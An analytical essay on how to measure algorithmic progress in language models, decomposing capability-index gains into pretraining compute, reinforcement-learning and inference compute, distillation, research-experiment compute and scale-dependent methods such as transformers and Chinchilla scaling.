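A model with 100 billion active parameters that makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt, generates 160 billion tokens. If the developer trains on all of them, generation takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP and training takes 9.6 × 10^22, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^23. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so this reinforcement learning adds 1.4%. The developer would need about 70 times as many attempts to match the compute used in pretraining.

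Early reasoning models seem to have added relatively little training compute. Ho and Berg thought that the models they studied, including o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek disclosed that reasoning training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for V3, the model it started from. If the extra compute was at most 20%, counting all training compute still leaves at least 68× of the original 82× for the step from GPT-4o to o3, so whether to count the extra compute made little difference at that time.

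Reinforcement learning soon used more compute. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said the model had taken about ten times as much training compute as o1, which presumably refers to reinforcement learning. In July 2025, xAI said Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining. If that is right, and Epoch AI's total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the model is too, Grok 4's reinforcement learning alone took more than twice the total training compute of most Claude models released in 2026.

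Outsiders can only put bounds on how much compute went into post-training the 2026 models. Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models was 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. If that estimate is right, any of these models that stayed below McCandlish's limit used less than 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for post-training, or 37% of its pretraining compute. The estimate rests on a guess about model size, and the bound doesn't apply to models above the limit.

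The returns to this compute are even less certain. The index rose by 0.23 units from o1 to o3. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute caused the entire rise, the slope is 0.23 / ln(10), or 0.10 units per factor of e, compared with 0.168 for pretraining compute. OpenAI probably also improved its methods between the two models, so the true slope is probably lower. Two models can't establish a scaling law, but they illustrate a difficulty with the full-training account.

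Suppose that pretraining stays fixed and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 0.23 units, with no change in methods. Each step is then worth 3.9 times the compute at the usual slope. The cost of a step depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer was already doing:

| Reinforcement-learning compute as a share of pretraining compute | Growth in total training compute | Residual in a full-training account |
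| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2% to 20% | 1.18× | 3.3× |
| From 20% to 200% | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| From 200% to 2,000% | 7× | 0.56× |

Methods do not change in any row, yet the calculation shows rapid algorithmic progress in the first row and regress in the last. It uses a single slope for all training compute, which assumes that an extra operation is equally useful in either stage. When reinforcement learning has received little compute, moving a small amount into it brings a large gain, and the calculation counts that gain in the residual as algorithmic progress.

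I think it is fair to call the gain in the top row algorithmic for the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning, since developers had to discover that it was worth paying for. Once every developer knows this, further gains come mostly from spending, and an account with a separate slope for reinforcement learning would describe them better. Estimating that slope requires a series of models that share a pretrained base and a training method but differ in the amount of reinforcement learning, and developers have published very few of these.

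The choice of account also affects yearly rates, though less than one might expect. Suppose total training compute grew 5× a year for two years while post-training rose from almost nothing to half of it. Pretraining compute would then have grown 3.5× a year. If effective compute grew 26× a year, the yearly residual is 5.3× in a full-training account and 7.5× in a pretraining-only one. Once post-training's share stops rising, pretraining and total compute grow at the same rate, so the two accounts give the same yearly residual.

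### What reasoning training was worth

Ho and Berg tried to measure the gain from reasoning training alone. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT series on a benchmark to pretraining compute. They then found the compute that corresponds to a reasoning model's score on the curve, and divided it by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

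For o1 relative to GPT-4o, the gain was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Repeating the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks and with other pairs of models gave gains between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. On these benchmarks, reasoning training was therefore plausibly a larger improvement than the transformer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so its gain can be divided further. About half of its gain over the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared without extended thinking. The two halves multiply, so a 10× gain is roughly 3× from training and another 3× from longer reasoning at answer time. If o3's 82× gain splits in the same way, training accounts for about 9× of it. The division isn't clean, because even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its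 predecessor.

Ho and Berg had to guess which models formed a pair. They assumed that o1 and o3 were built on GPT-4o and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and they described the Anthropic case as reading tea leaves. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published more than a year later fit those guesses well. These losses show that any difference in pretraining was too small to matter much, though they don't prove that the models share a pretraining run.

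Another weakness biases the estimate downward. Like the slope of 0.22 from all models, the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute because it includes some of the improvement from better methods. It therefore underestimates the extra compute needed to reach a given score, which makes the reasoning model's gain look smaller than it was.

The gain also depends on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a competition-mathematics benchmark as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, and GeoBench and a creative-writing test showed very little. Programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning and to benchmarks. An index built from such benchmarks will show more progress from post-training than one built from writing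 tasks.

### Loss-based and index-based rates

Estimates of algorithmic progress based on pretraining loss are lower than estimates based on an index, as they should be if post-training adds so much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months. That is 2^(12/8), or 2.8× a year, which Epoch AI's trends page rounds to 3×. The finding comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and co-authors, who used language models' prediction errors on standard texts from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues' central estimate from the index is 6× a year.

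The same essay cites two other figures near 3× a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× in 2025, and a paper on the falling price of benchmark performance estimated about 3× after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. These figures only weakly support the loss-based rate because neither isolates pretraining. Amodei's is a guess, and the paper measures the cost of running models.

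To explain the gap between 3× and 6×, post-training would have to contribute a factor of 2 a year, or about 5.7× (2^2.5) over the two and a half years that the index trend covers. Ho and Berg's central estimate of 10× exceeds that. Removing a single 10× gain over that period from a trend of 6× a year leaves 2.4× a year, slightly below the loss-based rate.

If reasoning explains the gap, the residual before reasoning models should be close to 3×. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that has continued into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) estimates that the ECI frontier rose about half as fast before the first reasoning models as it did afterward. Half of the later 14 points a year is 7, or 0.29 of the paper's units, which implies that effective compute grew about 5.7× a year. Dividing by compute growth of 5× a year leaves a residual of only 1.1×. But the compute used by the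 most capable models of that period grew much more slowly, by at most 1.55× a year, which gives a residual of at least 3.7×.

The loss-based rate lies between these two results, which is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it. Ordinary post-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, also raised scores before 2024, so even the earlier residual includes some gains from post-training.

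Post-training may not fully explain the difference between the two estimates, and the true difference may be small because their ranges are wide and overlap. The 2024 paper's 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to 1.8× to 5.3× a year, while the index-based estimate ranged from 1× to 50× across families. The two estimates also cover different years, and the loss-based one depends on the kind of statistical model that Parker Whitfill criticized.

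Better training data could also widen the gap. If a developer adds many worked mathematics problems to the pretraining text, the model may do much better on mathematics benchmarks while its error on encyclopedia articles hardly changes. A loss-based estimate would miss that gain even though it came from pretraining. OpenAI's test set consists of its own code, so its loss curve could miss different improvements.

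The size of reasoning training's effect is known well enough to say that post-training could explain the entire gap. Showing that it does would require measurements of loss, index score and compute for the same models over the same years.

### A jump or a rate

Converting the gain from reasoning training into a yearly rate requires choosing a period to spread it over, and the rate depends almost entirely on that choice. A 10× gain is 10× a year if spread over one year, 2.5× a year over two and a half years, and 1.26× a year over ten.

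Fitting a line can also exaggerate the effect of a single jump. If progress is otherwise steady, the jump comes halfway through the period, and the models are spread evenly over time, a least-squares line adds one and a half times the jump's average contribution to the slope. A 10× jump in the middle of two and a half years would therefore multiply the fitted annual rate by 4, rather than by the average of 2.5. If the measured rate were 6× a year, the underlying rate would be only 1.5×.

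Progress in methods consists largely of such jumps, each from a separate invention. If an analyst removed reasoning training as exceptional before calculating a rate, then the transformer and every other large improvement, the rate would describe only small improvements. Averaging is reasonable over a period long enough to contain several inventions of each size. The period since 2023 is too short for that, because one invention accounts for so much of the trend.

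There is also good evidence that reasoning training produced more than a single jump. Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI score of 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155 that December. OpenAI's pretraining loss had still hardly improved, so most of those 8 points must have come from later training stages or from more compute at answer time, which the Pro models use heavily. At 24 ECI points per unit of the paper's scale, this eight-month rise is equivalent to using about 7 times the compute.

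nostalgebraist's reading of the data points the same way. A single jump would have lifted a company's scores once and then let them rise at the old pace. Instead, the slope of OpenAI's own frontier roughly doubled in 2024 and stayed there, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes.

A steeper slope can still be temporary. If o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which came out only months earlier, that compute was growing far faster than total training compute. This was possible because it started at a few percent of the total. Once it makes up half, it can grow only slightly faster than the total, and gains that depended on its rapid growth will slow unless the methods improve.

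A forecaster who applies 6× to the coming year therefore assumes that post-training will contribute about as much as it did between 2023 and 2025. Reporting the parts separately is more informative. The introduction of reasoning training gave a gain of around 10×, with a range of 1× to 100×, and everything else gave about 2.4× a year. If a developer's reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as its pretraining, 2.4× a year is the better starting point, and the forecaster should raise it only for specific post-training improvements that seem likely to continue.

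## Compute spent outside the training run

Compute estimates, even those that include post-training, count only the compute used to train the final model. Developers also use compute for the model's reasoning on benchmark questions, for generating training text with other models, and for testing new methods. Analysts don't subtract the effect of this additional compute, so they attribute any resulting gains in index scores to better algorithms.

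### Reasoning effort

A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning per answer uses 10^16 FLOP per question, assuming two operations per active parameter per token. A set of 10,000 questions takes 10^20 FLOP, which is a hundred-thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP training run, so adding inference compute to training compute would hardly change the total. But the reasoning can raise the score a great deal, so an analyst has to correct the scores by comparing models that used the same amount of inference compute.

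Published indices don't make that comparison. In Ho and colleagues' index, GPT-5, o3 and o1 all appear at their "high" effort setting, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4, the leader in early 2023, had no such setting. Effort also differs among reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 with an allowance of 64,000 thinking tokens, and Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26 with 16,000. The gap of 0.04 corresponds to only 1.3 times the compute, but Opus 4 would probably have led by more with the same allowance.

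Testing one model at two compute settings isolates the effect of inference compute. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version of o3 on its ARC-AGI benchmark. The model scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The difference is 0.81 in log-odds, or 3.9 ECI points at ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. On average, ECI rises by about 4 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, so the extra inference compute had about the same effect as multiplying training compute by 2.6. This result comes from a single benchmark, and the lower setting already included long reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the value of the first few thousand tokens.

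Going from no reasoning to long reasoning has a larger effect, but the available pairs of models also differ in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.51 units above GPT-4o, and o1-mini scored 0.50 above GPT-4o mini, which Epoch AI presumes was its base model. Each gap is equivalent to about 20 times the compute. If half of each gap came from training and half from longer reasoning, as was roughly the case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain, longer reasoning was equivalent to about 4.5 times the compute. The same split gives 9 times for o3.

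Those factors are large enough to change the yearly residual. A 4.5× gain over the two and a half years of the index trend is 1.8× a year, and removing it lowers the residual from 5.3× to 2.9×. Removing a 9× gain instead lowers it to 2.2×.

The answer also depends on the level at which the analyst fixes inference compute. The next table combines the published scores of GPT-4o and o1 with two invented ones. It assumes that o1 would score 2.03 if it had to answer briefly, and that GPT-4o would score 1.85 if it could use as much inference compute as o1 on repeated attempts.

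| Inference budget | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers for both | 1.77 | 2.03 (assumed) | 4.7× |
| Long reasoning for both | 1.85 (assumed) | 2.28 | 13× |
| As published | 1.77 | 2.28 | 21× |

GPT-4o gains little from a larger inference budget because OpenAI hadn't trained it to use one. Comparing models at the larger budget therefore counts learning to use long reasoning as an improvement in methods, which seems right when the aim is to measure the best attainable performance. A comparison at the smaller budget is more relevant to cheap, high-volume uses. The published comparison overstates progress by either standard because it gives the newer model a larger budget than the older one.

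Fixing the budget in dollars would not hold inference compute constant. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6×, so each unit of computing capacity could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than raw chip speed suggests. A fixed dollar budget buys more reasoning every year, and some of the resulting rise in scores comes from better chips and serving software.

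The best correction would be an index that treats each effort setting as a separate model, as Anthropic's AECI does, and lists the operations used per answer. Analysts could then track the best score at each level of compute per answer. Without those data, a reasonable stopgap is to report the residual with and without an assumed gain from reasoning effort.

### Teachers and synthetic data

When a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, the usual compute figure leaves out both the cost of writing the text and the cost of training the model that wrote it. The first cost is easy to estimate. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter of the generator, and training on it takes six per parameter of the new model, so:

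generation compute / training compute ≈ synthetic share × generator size / (3 × model size)

The synthetic share is the fraction of training tokens that the generator produced, and both sizes are in active parameters. The formula assumes that the developer uses every generated token once.

The compute used to generate training text matters most when a large model writes the text for a small one, such as phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. If a generator with 100 billion active parameters wrote a fifth of phi-3-mini's training text, generation took 1.8 times as much compute as training. Counting that compute would lower phi-3-mini's advantage over the Llama 2 recipe from 11× to 4×. If Microsoft also discarded four of every five generated tokens, generation took almost nine times as much compute as training, and the advantage would nearly disappear.

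If 30% of a frontier model's training data is synthetic and the generator is about the model's own size, generating that data adds only 10% to training compute. Stanford's AI research institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining. Omitting generation therefore probably understates compute only modestly for the largest pretraining runs, unless developers discard most of what they generate.

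Training the teacher can take far more compute than generating its outputs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If Claude wrote 5,000 tokens per exchange and had 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models, generating these exchanges took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than Meta used to train its smallest Llama 2 model. Pretraining Claude took about 1,200 times as much compute as generating the exchanges, if Nesov's estimate of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP is right.

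How much of that compute an analyst should add to MiniMax's total depends on what they are estimating. If they want to know what another company would need to copy Claude, they should add only the generation compute, since Claude already exists. An estimate of what it would take to build the same model from nothing also has to include the compute used to train the teacher.

The choice also matters at the frontier, because OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges, at 40% utilization, gives about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1 to 5 × 10^25, with a midpoint of 2.2 × 10^25. Counting all of GPT-4.5's training compute toward o3 would bring o3's total to about 13 times GPT-4o's, which would leave a residual of only 6× from the 82× gain between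 GPT-4o and o3. With Nesov's much higher estimate for GPT-4o, the residual would be 35×.

Adding the full amount surely overcounts, because GPT-4.5 was also a product and one teacher can train many students. But the range from 6× to 82× shows how much an undisclosed teacher could affect the comparison between a single pair of models.

The effect on a yearly trend is smaller, because only growth in the omitted compute matters. If the compute for teachers and generators rose from almost nothing to the size of the final runs over two and a half years, true compute growth would be 6.6× a year rather than 5×, and the residual would fall from 5.3× to 4.0×.

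Making this correction model by model requires knowing which models had a teacher. Ho and colleagues left out known distilled models because compute from outside the final run could distort the relation between training compute and capability. They say large-scale synthetic data could cause the same distortion, but developers rarely disclose how much of it they used. A model's behavior is an unreliable clue to whether it had a teacher. Testers at Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this, because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

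### How much compute goes to research

Before a final training run, developers try ideas at smaller scales, compare versions of the training data, and train models that they never release. The best estimate of how much compute this takes is Epoch AI's, which covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced over the following months cost about $500 million.

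Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

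MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, though that is a lower limit because the total still includes Hailuo research. At all three companies, the remaining spending covers synthetic data as well as experiments.

These are also shares of spending, not of computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs fail or researchers stop to debug them. If research ran at half the utilization of final runs, the final runs' share of OpenAI's computing operations would still be only 17% or 18%.

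*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposes regular disclosure of how compute is allocated. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July. Among R&D work that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities.

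A split between safety and other research doesn't show how much compute went to final training runs, but Anthropic's total spending suggests that the share was small. Even ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP each would take about 3.5% of a year's spending on compute and infrastructure at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. That spending includes serving customers, so the runs' share of R&D compute would be higher, perhaps 7% if half the total went to R&D.

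OpenAI's step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 shows how this affects the residual. The index rose by 0.56 units, equivalent to 28 times the compute, while the final training run got smaller, so the usual calculation puts the algorithmic gain above 28×. But Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year, that is about 2.7 times as much R&D compute.

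It is better to treat growth in experiment compute as one of the causes of the residual than to subtract it along with the growth in training compute. An experiment produces knowledge that developers can use in every later model, and that competitors can often use too, whereas another trillion training tokens add capability to only one model. This raises the question of how much of the residual would remain without experiment compute.

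### If experiment compute stopped growing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* answers this with a standard economic model of research. A is again the factor by which methods multiply training compute, and E is the compute used for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much more progress a larger experiment budget brings. If β is positive, ideas become harder to find as A rises, so the same experiments produce a smaller percentage improvement.

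Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so in the long run:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of experiment compute halves that of methods. If the growth rate of training compute also halves, so does that of effective compute.

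An extended version of the model also accounts for researchers. Using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for OpenAI, it gives labor a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, with staff growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Most of the slowdown remains because training compute also grows more slowly.

The residual by itself is more sensitive to the role of researchers. Taken literally, the estimates for OpenAI imply a residual of only 2.2× a year when experiment compute grows 5×. The following calculations instead scale both versions of the model to give 5.3× under present conditions:

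| Yearly growth of experiment compute | Long-run residual if only compute matters | Long-run residual if staff also matter and keep growing 1.6× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5× | 5.3× | 5.3× |
| 2.5× | 2.6× | 3.4× |
| None | 1× | 1.9× |

The middle row matches the recent growth in sales of AI computing power. A slowdown might not affect the leading developers immediately, because they can take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company started with an eighth of the world's compute and increased its compute 5× a year while the total grew 2.5× a year, it would have all of it after three years, so its growth would have to slow before then.

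If experiment compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving, but the yearly improvement would fall toward its long-run value of 1×. With β equal to 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute adds the same absolute amount to A each year. If the residual starts at 5.3× a year, methods would improve 2.7-fold in the first year without growth, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third.

### Evidence on the dependence

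Whitfill, Snodin and Becker point out that OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizons of its models both grew exponentially from the late 2010s to 2025, at nearly the same rate. The model predicts steady growth in both, but many other models would too. Research staff and revenue also grew, and any two exponential trends are proportional on a logarithmic scale. Since neither trend slowed during the period, the data can't show what a slowdown would do.

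The three researchers also tested whether time horizons rise steadily with training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between models and benchmarks, and 95% after a further correction for how each developer balanced model size and data. This supports the part of the model about training compute, but doesn't test the model's assumption that more experiments produce better methods.

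Better evidence would come from companies that had different mixes of compute and staff. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace research compute. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a company short of chips could make up for it with more or better researchers. When the model also accounts for the growing cost of experiments at the scale of frontier models, the two are strong complements, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

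The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need to test ideas at frontier scale. If they do, the 1.9× in the table's last row is too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that a growing staff can partly make up for fixed compute.

Some improvements take little compute to develop. For example, a faster way to carry out the same mathematical operation gives the same result, so developers can check it without a large training run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. He concluded that compute limits alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

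That is the best evidence against a tight dependence, but it covers only innovations that succeeded. Developers also have to spend compute on testing ideas that fail, which a list of adopted methods leaves out. The yearly doubling also means that a fixed compute budget covers less over time. If an experiment needs 1% of a developer's research compute today, its successor would need all of that compute in less than seven years.

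MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much on R&D compute as OpenAI, yet both produced competitive models. Denain and Wu note that companies behind the frontier can skip expensive experiments by learning what worked elsewhere, though Z.ai's low share of compute spending on final training runs doesn't fit that pattern. The success of smaller companies is therefore compatible with progress depending on experiments, because a follower can rely heavily on the leaders' experiments while running few of its own.

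Developers' spending suggests that algorithmic progress depends strongly on compute for experiments. OpenAI spent most of its R&D compute outside final training runs, which it probably wouldn't have done if that work had little value. But spending reflects what developers expect to gain, and they might have lost little by running a third fewer experiments.

Automation is now making research labor dependent on chips as well. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. Epoch AI finds that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has been doubling roughly every month. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs AI researchers as a separate input from the compute for their experiments, and either could become the bottleneck. If the number of chips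 stopped growing, a developer could run more AI researchers only by reducing the compute each one uses or by taking compute from experiments, training or customers.

Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure how well labor can replace compute. Such a trial could give similar research teams different compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. It could resolve the conflict between the two versions of their model only if some budgets were large enough for experiments near frontier scale.

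## Methods whose benefit depends on the scale of training

Dividing effective-compute growth by physical compute growth gives a single factor for better methods. That makes sense only if those methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor in training runs of every size. The transformer, probably the most important innovation in language models, seems to have saved far more compute in large runs than in small ones. When developers adopt such a method and also enlarge their runs, part of the gain depends on both changes, but the usual calculation attributes it to only one of them.

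### Parallel and diverging lines

On a chart of index score against the logarithm of training compute, last year's methods form a rising straight line and this year's methods form a second line above it. Last year's model is on the lower line, and this year's larger model is on the upper one. An analyst wants to know how much of the gain in score came from more compute and how much came from better methods.

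In the formula C = k × ln(F) + b, methods that raise only b add the same number of points to C at any amount of compute F. The old and new lines are therefore parallel, and the methods get the same credit whether the analyst adds the compute first or the methods first.

Methods that raise k make the line steeper, so the gap between the lines widens as compute grows. If the analyst adds the compute first, the step up comes where the gap is wide, and methods get more credit. If the methods come first, the step up is smaller, and the move along the steeper line gives compute more credit. With k₁ and k₂ as the old and new slopes and G as the growth in compute, the full gain is:

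ΔC = k₁ × ln(G) + (gain from the new methods at the old scale) + (k₂ − k₁) × ln(G)

The last term is zero if either compute or the slope stays the same. Compute and methods produce it together, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

### One year with two correct answers

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

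The company could also train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5. If the lines were parallel, the two factors would be equal.

Effective compute grew tenfold in total, and there are three ways to write that:

- 3 × 3.3, with compute added first
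- 2.5 × 4, with methods added first
- 3 × 2.5 × 1.33, with the joint part kept separate

The second version credits compute with a factor of 4, although the company only tripled it, because tripling compute with the new methods is worth as much as quadrupling it with the old ones. The slope k must therefore have risen by 26%. The order also determines whether compute or methods contributed more, since methods account for 52% of the logarithmic growth if compute comes first and 40% if methods come first.

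Extending both lines shows how much the answer can vary:

| Training compute | Factor saved by the 2026 methods |
| --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.4× |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.5× |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3× |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8.4× |

Below about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the 2026 methods would be worse than the old ones. Real lines may not stay straight over such a range, but how much better the 2026 methods are depends on the scale of training.

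Economists call this the base-year problem. To measure inflation, a statistical office compares what a fixed basket of goods costs in two years. It usually finds more inflation with the first year's basket than with the second's, because people buy less of whatever has become relatively expensive. Both results are correct for their baskets. Irving Fisher recommended taking the geometric mean of the two, which would give 2.9× in Davidson's example. That is a reasonable summary, but it measures neither what the old methods would have needed to match the 2026 model nor what the new methods would have achieved without more compute.

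### Old methods retrained

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained old and new designs side by side to look for such methods. They wanted to explain the loss-based estimate that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most changes had little effect. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a better placement of the normalization step by 1.87. Different learning rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

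The efficiency gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual estimates, including the one for the transformer itself, gives 21.7×, but the modern model was only 7.9× as efficient as the older baseline design. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations outside these experiments still left the total below 100×.

The baseline was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, 2017-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes, and fitted a power law to each. Loss above an estimated floor scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for the older transformers and −0.093 for the modern ones. The two kinds of transformer improve at nearly the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. LSTMs improve more slowly,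 and the modern transformer's compute advantage over them grew from 7.9× at one loss level to 29× at a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent change by calculation. A developer with a fixed compute budget must trade off model size against the amount of training text. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the saving from switching to the Chinchilla rule, which gives only about 1.2× for a run of 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18× at 10^24. They caution that nobody knows which rule many of the older models followed.

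Finally, they extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that the trend for notable models reached in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Switch to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a constant saving | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, which better data or untested innovations might explain. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain that the researchers reconstructed and a little over 70% of the full 22,000×.

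The shares are more reliable than the total. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation that Anson Ho calls heroic in his essay for Epoch AI. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit at 10^16 FLOP, moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as about 36,000×. Across that range, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total.

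The study probably missed some scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a constant compute saving of 2× to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger savings that grow with compute. One estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that 2× is too low for large runs.

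The choice of reference method can matter even more than the choice of scale. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage widens as the runs grow, but it stays flat relative to ordinary transformers if the mixture-of-experts saving is a constant 2×. An analyst who uses an old reference method can therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody has developed a new method.

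### What index scores can show

These experiments measured only pretraining loss, so they provide no evidence about post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, since a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, but there is no clean measurement of this. Some data improvements may instead help less as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

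A capability index captures the effects of all these methods, but the available scores are too sparse to show how the effects change with scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that algorithmic progress could change k, so that compute requirements fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They did not have enough data to test this in detail and assumed in their results that it does not happen.

If Llama 3.1's slope is as low as estimated, k has fallen, whereas it rose when transformers replaced LSTMs. But the estimate is too uncertain to show whether k has fallen.

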